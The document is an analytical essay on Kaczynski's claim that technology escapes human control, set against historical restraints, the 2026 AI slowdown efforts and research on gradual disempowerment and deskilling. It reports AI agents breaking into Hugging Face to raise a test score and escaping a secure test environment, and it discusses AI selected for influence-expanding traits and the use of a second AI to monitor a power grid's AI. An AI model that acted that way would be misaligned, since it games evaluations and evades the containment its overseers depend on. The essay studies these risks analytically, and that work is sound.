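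The story is partly right about how people judge compromises, but it leaves out what the weak neighbor gets in return. People gave up some independence for clean water and telephones, and most of them were glad to. A closer comparison would be a man who sells his land in pieces at prices he likes. He too may end up with no land and regret it, but he would have sold it willingly. The story also treats technology as a neighbor with its own demands, when those demands come from carmakers, commuters and town councils, and many of the people making them are also pedestrians.

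### Why laws lapse and inventions stay

Kaczynski also argues that within a given society technology moves in only one direction (§129). People and the system both come to depend on an invention, and can then give it up only if something more advanced replaces it. The system could hardly survive without computers, for instance. Laws and customs, he says, all break down eventually (§133). A society might forbid the genetic engineering of human beings, but the technique would still exist, and people could use it once the law failed.

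A ban lasts only if its defenders hold off its opponents every year. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of collapsing in any given year. It will probably collapse within 35 years, and its chance of lasting a century is about 13 percent.

Kaczynski also thought that the defenders of freedom would be tired and outnumbered. Many threats to freedom arise at once, and each would take a long struggle to stop (§130). Specialists usually put their work first when it conflicts with freedom (§131). Scientists are rewarded by their research, whereas reformers are only trying to prevent something bad, and he believed people work less persistently for that (§132). He expected reformers to relax after a victory while scientists continued their research.

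The calculation assumes that one failure is final, though governments can restore a law they have repealed. Kaczynski has to answer that by then people will depend on the technology, but this is sometimes false. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and its passengers went back to slower aircraft without much trouble. He also knew that technology can regress on a large scale. In *The Road to Revolution*, a collection that includes the manifesto, he notes that Europeans lost Roman methods of road building and sanitation when the empire fell apart (§208). He did not consider this an exception, because the society itself had collapsed.

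### Where people have restrained a technology

The ozone treaty is the clearest success. Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to control them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually signed (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Some substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

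The ozone hole over Antarctica still varies a good deal from year to year. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2026). In September 2026 it grew to 10.5 million square miles, though the long-term recovery is still on track, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Scientists projected in 2022 that if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (Down To Earth, *World Ozone Day*). Newer research suggests that space debris and the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026).

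Governments removed a harmful group of chemicals without people having to give up their refrigerators. This counts against a strong reading of §121, and against Kaczynski's claim that societies rarely or never solve major problems through a rational plan (§137). Governments had signed the treaty eight years before he published that claim, but he does not mention it there. The change in chemicals does fit his exception for technologies replaced by newer ones.

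Human cloning has been easier to restrain. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and in 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol against cloning human beings. Many countries passed their own bans, though the United States has no federal one, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration. Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The restraint has lasted almost thirty years, but it has required little sacrifice, since few people want a clone and most cloned embryos die.

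Heritable gene editing is a better test, because Kaczynski made a prediction about it. It changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. He wrote in §124 that no code of ethics restricting genetic engineering to a minor role "could stand up for long". A 1997 European treaty forbids heritable changes, and in 2015 the US Congress barred its drug regulator from considering applications for them, a restriction it has repeatedly renewed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China made the practice a crime in 2021. By late 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, while professional societies were calling for a ten-year moratorium.

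Kaczynski was right that people would welcome genetic treatment for disease. Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease in 2023, with hardly any opposition. But that therapy changes only the patient. Bans on edits that descendants would inherit have mostly held for nearly three decades, though embryo editing has been too risky for most parents to want during that time. If it becomes safe, the bans will have to withstand much stronger demand.

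Nuclear weapons come closest to Kaczynski's pattern, in which the laws restraining a technology lapse while the technology remains. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped prevent that, and only nine countries have them today. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

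These cases show that people can sometimes restrain a technology. They also suggest that restraint is easiest when a substitute exists or when few people want the technology anyway. It is much harder when a technology gives its owner an advantage over rivals, a problem Kaczynski put at the center of his 2016 book.

### Could anything prove him wrong?

Kaczynski's first reply to such cases is to narrow his claim. In *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2022), he grants that people can decide what to do with a particular technology at a particular time, but says they cannot control the overall development of technology or its long-term effects on society. He even saw some use in partial restraints, and wrote to the philosopher David Skrbina in 2004 that slowing biotechnology might gain time.

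Kaczynski's second reply, in §139, is that if environmental problems are ever solved, it will be because solving them is in the system's long-term interest, whereas preserving freedom is not. The ozone treaty fits this rather well. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* says that President Trump signed legislation connected with the treaty's latest amendment at the request of industry groups. The argument can also be applied to smoking, since healthy workers are useful to the system, and to nuclear war, which would destroy the system along with everyone else.

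If we can discover the system's interest only by seeing which problems get solved, this reply means that no solved problem can count against Kaczynski's argument. He does try to define that interest in advance, as having as much control over human behavior as possible. But in a note to the same paragraph, he adds that limited freedom also serves the system, for example because economic freedom promotes growth. He says the individual is always on a leash, "even if the leash is sometimes long".

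Kaczynski thought that owning a gun puts part of a person's security in their own hands, which he counted as autonomy. In 1995 he suggested that possessing any firearm might one day become a crime. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled instead that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home. A defender of Kaczynski could reply that the ruling allowed people more freedom but left them under the system's control. It is hard to think of a legal victory for freedom that he couldn't describe in the same way, which makes his argument difficult to test against such cases.

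He treats his own failed forecasts similarly, though more candidly. In 1995 he predicted compulsory treatments to stop children from growing up to be criminals. In a 2016 note, Kaczynski admits that these had not arrived and concludes that threats to freedom tend to come from directions nobody expected. His new example is people's dependence on computers and electronic media. He may well be right about that, but his theory is hard to disprove if neither the absence of a predicted threat nor the arrival of a different one counts against it.

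His claim can be restated so that evidence could refute it, as the prediction that industrial societies will not give up a large economic or military advantage for generations merely to let individuals and small groups run their own lives. The Amish do something like this, having refused private cars and mains electricity for about a century to keep their communities close. In a note, Kaczynski calls them a partial exception to a related claim, that the system must keep small communities weak, and says that such groups have little effect on wider society. The Amish also rely on that society for markets, hospitals and defense. No industrial country has made the same choice, so the restated claim has not been refuted, though it is much more modest than the one in the manifesto.

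### Ellul, Winner and Feenberg

The belief that technology has escaped human control is much older than the manifesto. According to The Society Pages, his brother said Kaczynski treated Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* as his "bible". Kaczynski also told a psychiatrist that he was delighted to find a writer who said what he was already thinking. In a 2007 postscript, printed in *The Road to Revolution*, he explains that he never meant the manifesto to be original. He wanted to set out certain points briefly for readers who would never work through a book like Ellul's.

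Ellul used "technique" to mean the efficient methods people use in offices, schools and sports as well as the machines in factories. He argued that techniques are so interconnected that nobody can change one without affecting many others, and that they multiply largely regardless of what anyone wants or thinks right. Kaczynski's stories of the car and the two neighbors make such claims much easier to follow.

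Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) traces the theme of runaway technology through two centuries of political thought. Winner, a political theorist, shares several of Kaczynski's worries. He describes "technological drift", in which the unintended effects of many innovations take a society in a direction it never chose, and "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. But he also observes that people accepted these disruptions as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" about the alternatives. He compares technologies to legislation because both set rules for how people live, and he thinks citizens should debate them accordingly. The car is a good example, and Kaczynski's account of it is consistent with Winner's argument. However, Winner's remedy is more politics, which Kaczynski thought could only slow these changes.

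The philosopher Andrew Feenberg goes further and rejects what he regards as Ellul's fatalism. He argues that technical requirements almost never dictate a single design, so social interests help decide which one is adopted, and people who organize can change the result. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, but owners resisted regulation because safer boilers cost more, and Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852. Today people don't think of a safe boiler as a compromise between technology and human welfare, because safety has become part of a boiler's basic design. If Feenberg is right, a redesign can sometimes advance both technology and freedom, whereas the neighbors who represent them in Kaczynski's story divide a fixed amount of land.

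Feenberg's view explains the boilers and the ozone treaty better than Kaczynski's does, but it would not have persuaded Kaczynski. Feenberg wants people to govern technology together, which Kaczynski did not count as freedom when very large numbers of people are involved. He argued that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has on average a one-millionth share in making it (§117), even if it is put to a vote.

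## Competition between organizations: the theory in his 2016 book

In the manifesto, Kaczynski mostly treated the system as one thing with one interest. In his 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he divides it into rivals, such as states, companies and political parties, and argues that none of them can hold back without losing ground to the others. This better explains why people might see a danger coming and still not stop. The book sets out the theory in two chapters before turning to revolutionary strategy, and its second edition (Kaczynski, 2020) closely follows the first.

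### Why nobody can steer a society

In his first chapter, Kaczynski gives fuller reasons for the manifesto's claim that people cannot predict, and so cannot control, how their society will develop in the long run. He accepts that economists can foresee some immediate effects of a change in interest rates. Over longer periods, he says, failure is the norm, and he lists failures from ancient Rome to the Internet. One of his better examples is Prohibition, which by his figures cut drinking per person in the United States by 60 or 70 percent but also made criminal gangs rich. Americans repealed it in 1933.

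He gives several reasons why prediction fails. One is the number of things to calculate. He cites an estimate that working out rational prices for the American economy alone would mean handling 60 trillion simultaneous equations, before anyone added politics or psychology. Another is chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting data grow until they ruin the forecast. His illustration is a sequence in which each number comes from the one before it:

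xₙ₊₁ = A·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With A = 3.7, a sequence that starts at 0.400 and one that starts at 0.401 are still close after five steps (0.913 and 0.916), but after 14 steps they have reached 0.73 and 0.49. Each extra decimal place of precision in the data would delay the divergence by only a few steps. He argues that better computers won't make prediction reliable either, because a society with more computing power is also more complicated. Its forecasts may also change the behavior they are meant to predict.

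Kaczynski himself raises the best objection, that a driver on a rough hillside doesn't need to know the car's whole path in advance because he can correct his mistakes as he goes. He replies that people disagree about where to go, and that even when they agree, each may gain by leaving the effort to others. He adds that leaders have less power than they seem to. President Truman complained that he spent most of his time persuading people to do what they should have done anyway, and Stalin's labor laws hardly stopped workers from changing jobs. Even a wise dictator would need a long line of successors with the same values.

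In an appendix, Kaczynski considers letting a supercomputer with permanently fixed values govern society. He thinks precise values would sometimes produce decisions that almost everyone found unreasonable, while vague ones would let the computer justify nearly anything. Somebody would also have to choose the values and put the computer in power.

Jacobi, a sympathetic reviewer, found the chapter a little hyperbolic in places but its argument irrefutable. The argument is strong against planning a whole society for a century, but much weaker against the modest aim of avoiding particular disasters, which may be possible even for people who cannot choose their society's long-term course. Americans, for example, saw what Prohibition was doing and reversed it within 14 years. Kaczynski also collects failures without counting successes, although he admits in a note that there are at least three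 kinds of exception.

If nobody can foresee how a society will develop, as Kaczynski argues in the chapter, it is hard to see how he himself can know that this one will destroy itself. He says that rough long-term forecasts are often possible, and that predicting failure is generally safer than predicting success. That is reasonable, but he still has to explain why the system would fail, which he tries to do in his second chapter.

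### The seven propositions

A self-propagating system, in Kaczynski's sense, is anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, by growing or by giving rise to new systems like itself. Wolf packs, corporations, churches and nations all qualify, and nobody in them has to intend the result. He puts forward seven propositions about such systems:

1. Wherever the environment is rich enough, self-propagating systems will appear, and natural selection will produce some with increasingly subtle ways of surviving and spreading.
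2. Over short periods, natural selection favors systems that go after immediate advantage and largely ignore later consequences.
3. Smaller systems come to depend on the larger system they belong to, and on the particular conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area in which a system can operate.
5. No other limit on area applies consistently, so some human groups will expand almost as far as transport and communication allow.
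6. Today some groups will therefore operate across the whole globe, and the same would be true if machines replaced people.
7. A fairly small number of these global systems will end up with most of the power.

Kaczynski illustrates the second proposition, the most important one, with a forested region divided among small rival kingdoms. Those that clear the most land grow the most food, support the most people and raise the largest armies. A kingdom that spares its trees falls to its neighbors, so reckless kingdoms take over the region, and deforestation eventually ruins them all.

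He then applies this to the whole world. A few global powers use modern technology to compete for immediate advantage, and their competition disrupts conditions that everything else has come to depend on. Fast transport and communication also let a breakdown in one place spread everywhere, so no separate region is left to start again. He concludes that complex life will probably not survive. But he calls this a personal opinion that he hasn't proved, and says that he is going "out on a limb" in this chapter and that reasonable people may disagree with him.

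### Two kingdoms, with numbers

Kaczynski gives no figures for his kingdoms, but invented ones can show what his argument depends on. Suppose two kingdoms each start with a strength of 100. One clears its forest recklessly and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other spares some trees and grows by 3 percent. After 10 years their strengths are 163 and 134. After 37 years they are 608 and 299, so the reckless kingdom is more than twice as strong. If that is enough for conquest, the careful kingdom disappears. If the soil then fails in year 60, the reckless kingdom collapses too, and no other kingdom is left to replace it.

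The result depends on which happens first. If the soil fails in year 30, the reckless kingdom is only 1.8 times as strong as its neighbor, and the careful kingdom outlives it, provided the damage doesn't cross the border. One of Kaczynski's examples seems similar. He argues that competition pushed American lenders into risky home loans before the financial crisis that began in 2007. But the loans bankrupted many of those lenders within a few years, while some more cautious banks survived. He also concedes that Fannie Mae, a giant government-sponsored company, could have refused such loans without endangering itself.

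Restraint can also survive if someone punishes recklessness. Suppose the kingdoms join a league that sends inspectors into the forests. Overclearing still adds two percentage points to a kingdom's growth, but the league imposes a ten-point penalty in any year when it catches the kingdom doing it. Overclearing then lowers a kingdom's average growth if the inspectors catch it more than one time in five. The league must be able to see the forests and must be stronger than any member that refuses to accept the penalty.

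Even without a league, repeated dealings may be enough to sustain restraint. Suppose that each year both kingdoms gain 3 if both hold back, and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. In any single year, a kingdom gains more by not holding back, whatever its neighbor does. But suppose each kingdom will hold back only until the other cheats, and that after each year the dealings continue for another year with probability p. Continued restraint yields an average total of 3/(1 − p), and cheating at once yields 5 + p/(1 − p). Restraint yields more when p is above one half. This reasoning fails if a kingdom can hide its cheating, or if one year's advantage is enough to conquer the neighbor before it can retaliate.

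So Proposition 2 holds only under some conditions. Organizations that show restraint lose when their less restrained rivals' advantage grows quickly, the damage comes late and nobody can penalize those rivals.

Kaczynski considered an agreement but thought it would fail. He points out that the leading powers had not managed to abolish war or nuclear weapons, or to limit carbon dioxide. Even a general peace would break down, he argues, because accidents would still spread through a tightly connected world, new rivals would keep appearing, and the members would turn on one another once they had no outside enemy. He cites the United States after 1783, when the states, at peace with Britain, quarreled and put up tariffs against each other. The example doesn't strongly support either side, because by 1789 the states had a stronger federal government and a constitution that ended those tariffs,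 but it later took a civil war to keep the union together.

Kaczynski compares global powers to the cells of an animal's body, which compete destructively only when something goes wrong, as in cancer. He says this cooperation took hundreds of millions of years of selection to evolve, usually among millions of individuals in each generation. He argues that natural selection will never have time to make global powers cooperate as cells do, because they number in the dozens or perhaps hundreds and a few failures could wreck the whole world.

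But if selection among so few competitors is too weak to produce cooperation, it may also be too weak to ensure that the most reckless win. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and a state that gives up some advantage usually survives. Proposition 2 fits companies better, because competition regularly puts them out of business.

### From companies to AIs

Others have since applied similar reasoning to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection works on anything that competes and varies, including artificial agents, and that the most successful AIs would probably have undesirable traits. He called such traits selfish, but they need not involve a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word for any trait that expands the influence of AIs at people's expense. An AI could do this by helping engineers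 build a more intelligent successor whose workings they understand less well.

Kaczynski's competitors are mainly organizations, whereas Hendrycks's are the AIs themselves. Hendrycks proposed institutions that encourage cooperation and constraints on AIs, but Kaczynski thought nobody could make such remedies last. An obvious objection to Hendrycks is that developers and customers select the AIs and can favor obedient ones, much as breeders favored tame dogs. However, they can only select against faults they can detect, and a developer in a hurry has less time to look for them.

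More recent work focuses on that hurry. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. He thinks developers could reduce the danger by testing models together and sharing information, but that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, similarly wrote that the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that he believed legislation was the only solution.

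### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The two kingdoms face the same kind of choice each year.

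Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. As The Decoder explains, they wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down if necessary. They did not ask for a pause. Kaczynski would have recognized the problem they described, but he would not have expected a government to solve it.

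Amodei went further on September 12, when he published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object if each company decides separately to slow down, according to a longer version of the report (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

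Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

If the plaintiffs are right, a company may lawfully slow down alone and risk falling behind, but it may not reduce that risk by agreeing with its rivals to slow down together. This is close to the trap that Kaczynski describes, except that part of it comes from antitrust law rather than natural selection. That law exists to keep companies competing, and Congress could change it.

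The legal risk also depends on how much commitment a scheme requires. Lawfare discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Purely voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern, because they involve no agreement. But they may also do little to restrain anyone, since the two kingdoms needed a penalty, or at least the threat of retaliation, to keep each other honest.

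Some restraint has happened without an agreement. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. The two pauses are evidence against a strict reading of Proposition 2, but weak evidence if they were short or if OpenAI needed the time to repair its own security.

The executives who publicly support a slowdown may sincerely fear what they are building. But a joint slowdown might also protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, in which case their support would fit Proposition 2 quite well. Better evidence would come from a developer that gave up a large advantage and then either kept its place or lost it to a less careful competitor.

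An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese rivals. In January, Amodei wrote that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would continue, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop. If AI research moved so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive, a country that had held back would have no chance to retaliate, and the expectation of future dealings would no longer encourage restraint. An agreement would then need inspectors who could detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

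## Dependence: how people could lose control without a takeover

Competition also gives companies and governments a reason to hand decisions to machines, because a rival that decides faster or better may win. Kaczynski described where this could lead in a passage of the manifesto that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy later made famous. He assumes that computer scientists build intelligent machines that can do everything better than people can (§172). Vast, organized systems of machines then do all the work, and people either let them make their own decisions without oversight or keep control of them. If people keep control, he expects a tiny elite to hold it. He discusses what happens if people let the machines decide in §173.

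### The argument of §173

Kaczynski declines to guess how machines with that much freedom would behave, and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He anticipates the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to give machines all the power. His answer is that he supposes neither a voluntary surrender by people nor a seizure of power by machines. He thinks people could drift into dependence, in five steps:

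1. Machines' decisions bring better results than people's decisions.
2. People therefore let machines make more and more of their decisions, especially as society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would "amount to suicide".
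5. The machines are then in effective control, whoever is officially in charge.

The argument doesn't require machines to have ambitions, be hostile or disobey instructions. It also doesn't require §172's assumption that they are better than people at everything, because people could come to depend on them for electricity while still running their own schools. This resembles Kaczynski's example of the car, in which many sensible choices together remove the option of doing without one. But people who depend on cars still decide where to drive them, so depending on a technology doesn't always mean losing control of it.

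### Butler and Forster

The idea is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a New Zealand newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving far faster than animals, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He urged readers to destroy every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, their servitude had begun. A scholar in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) reckons that if people lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make more, humanity would die out within six weeks. Butler was partly joking, but Kaczynski made essentially the same claim about switching machines off.

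Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, suggests that Kaczynski may have borrowed from Butler when he compared the people of the future to "domestic animals" (§174). The resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, as it was with Mumford and Zerzan.

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is closer to §173 in its details. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, people complain and then get used to the faults, and when it stops, the people underground die. Kaczynski sets aside the danger of such a breakdown, because he assumes that the bugs have been worked out (§171). But a society that has forgotten how to repair its machines is in danger even if the machines never make a decision that anyone would object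 to.

### Better by whose measure?

Somebody has to choose how to measure whether decisions bring better results, but Kaczynski writes as if everyone could see which ones did. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. In randomized trials, doctors who use it find more adenomas, the kind of polyp that most often becomes cancerous, so by that measure they do better with AI.

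*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a research review, notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more very small polyps reduces deaths from cancer. It also reports a 39 percent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. A hospital may need years to learn how many cancers it prevented, though it can count the adenomas it finds right away.

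This makes Kaczynski's first step less certain and the drift into dependence more worrying. He assumed that people would get better results by handing over their decisions. If managers instead delegate any task on which AI scores well by a convenient measure, people could become just as dependent without getting much in return.

### Do people lose the skill?

Decisions can become too hard for people either because the decisions grow more complex, as Kaczynski expected, or because people get worse at making them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* describes three connected ways doctors might lose skill. Two of them are automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly) and cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to the machine).

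The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centers. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations but in only 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the study was not randomized and that its two periods were short. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

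A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. Six of the 13 doctors finished worse than they started, five better and two about the same. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

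The studies measured different things at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to §173, because people who suddenly had to switch off a machine would have been using it until then. The Norwegian result gives some hope that they would regain their skills with practice.

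Neither study comes close to showing that people have lost control. The Polish doctors could still examine patients without AI, though they found adenomas in about six fewer patients per hundred. All the doctors had learned the procedure before the studies began. Kaczynski's argument depends more on the next generation, who might never learn to do the work without AI, and neither study included such people.

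### What AI researchers delegate

AI companies are delegating some of their own research to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Longer work still needed more supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

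These figures support Kaczynski's second step. The share of medium-length tasks that agents could finish alone doubled within seven months, in a field whose workers understand AI's faults better than almost anyone. But OpenAI measured its own agents on its own work, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from choosing more suitable tasks. The success rates also don't measure whether researchers could still do the work themselves, which is the subject of the third step.

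The agents did especially well at checking training runs, which is a form of supervision. If people stop doing that work early, they may take longer to notice other problems.

### A power grid, from advice to dependence

A power grid must balance supply and demand at every moment, so engineers decide which power stations should run and how much electricity each line can carry. Computers already do much of the calculation. Suppose a company adds an AI that recommends a plan for each day. At first the engineers compare its plans with theirs. After two years its plans have proved cheaper and caused fewer faults, so the engineers stop making their own. The company now lets the AI act directly unless an engineer vetoes its decision. Vetoes become rare, because the engineers who use them are usually wrong and have to explain themselves afterwards.

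The AI can coordinate millions of home batteries and car chargers second by second, which no team of people could do, so planners then install more of these devices. Experienced engineers retire, and the company replaces only some of them. The company also saves money by closing spare power stations. If peak demand is 100 units, and engineers needed 120 units of capacity to run the grid safely but the AI needs only 108, the company closes 12 units' worth of old stations.

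If the company switches the AI off, its engineers can safely supply 90 units (108 divided by 1.2), a tenth less than people want at the peak. That means planned power cuts on cold evenings, which is far from suicide. But the engineers may no longer know how to run the new network. In that case the whole grid fails, followed by water pumps, telephones and eventually hospitals as their generators run out of fuel. The company lost control through a series of improvements, without anyone there deciding to give it up, and most of its customers paid less for electricity.

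The company could have kept a way to run the grid without AI. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and utility workers restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. The company could likewise have kept its old stations, trained engineers in simulators, and switched the AI off for a few hours every month. This costs money every year and looks wasteful until it is needed, so a company with competitors would be tempted to cut it. But most grids are regulated monopolies, and a regulator can require every operator to keep a fallback. Fallbacks are harder to protect in industries where companies compete across borders.

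A second AI might help engineers supervise the first. Suppose the grid's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them bad, and the engineers have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, they have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one bad decision. If the second AI picks out the 100 most suspicious decisions and eight of the bad ones are among them, the engineers see eight. This works only if the second AI doesn't share the first's blind spots and the engineers can still recognize a mistake when they see one. If they can't, they have delegated the supervision too. Checking a decision is often easier than making it. An engineer who could never have found the cheapest plan can still see that it overloads a line, though it is much harder to tell whether the plan would survive a rare storm.

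The largest gap in §173 is that Kaczynski considers only whether people can turn the machines off, not whether they can modify or replace them. A city cannot do without electricity, but it can replace the software that runs its grid, one region at a time, without a blackout. People who depend on machines may still control which ones they use, provided they have an alternative supplier and someone competent to judge whether the replacement is better. Kaczynski's third step therefore matters more than his fourth, since people who keep enough expertise can correct machines that they can't live without.

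### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society as AI replaces human work and judgment in many small steps, even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no machine plots to take power. Their survey of earlier work starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002 and does not mention Kaczynski.

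Kaczynski explains why people might be unable to take their decisions back from machines, but not why the machines' decisions would be bad for them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest a reason. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kaczynski discussed a world in which nobody needs most people's work, but only for the case where an elite keeps control. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this loss of usefulness as a cause of people losing control.

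The mechanism is easiest to see in the economy. About 60 percent of US national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI does the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so a society could lose its skills before AI has fully replaced them.

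Their account of culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such ideas circulating. Governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and a soldier or official can refuse an order. States that rely on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing might have even less reason to listen.

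Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if a healthy government rescued people from a bad economy, the rescue could shift the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that restrain them.

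Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Researchers could measure the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and limit what AI systems may own. People could strengthen their own position with faster democratic procedures, AI that represents their interests, and rules that make AI's work understandable. The fourth remedy is basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries gain more from evading a limit the more it holds them back. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Kaczynski would have agreed about the stopgaps, but Kulveit and colleagues still think it is possible to intervene without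 giving up modern technology.

### Would everyone lose control, and would they let it happen?

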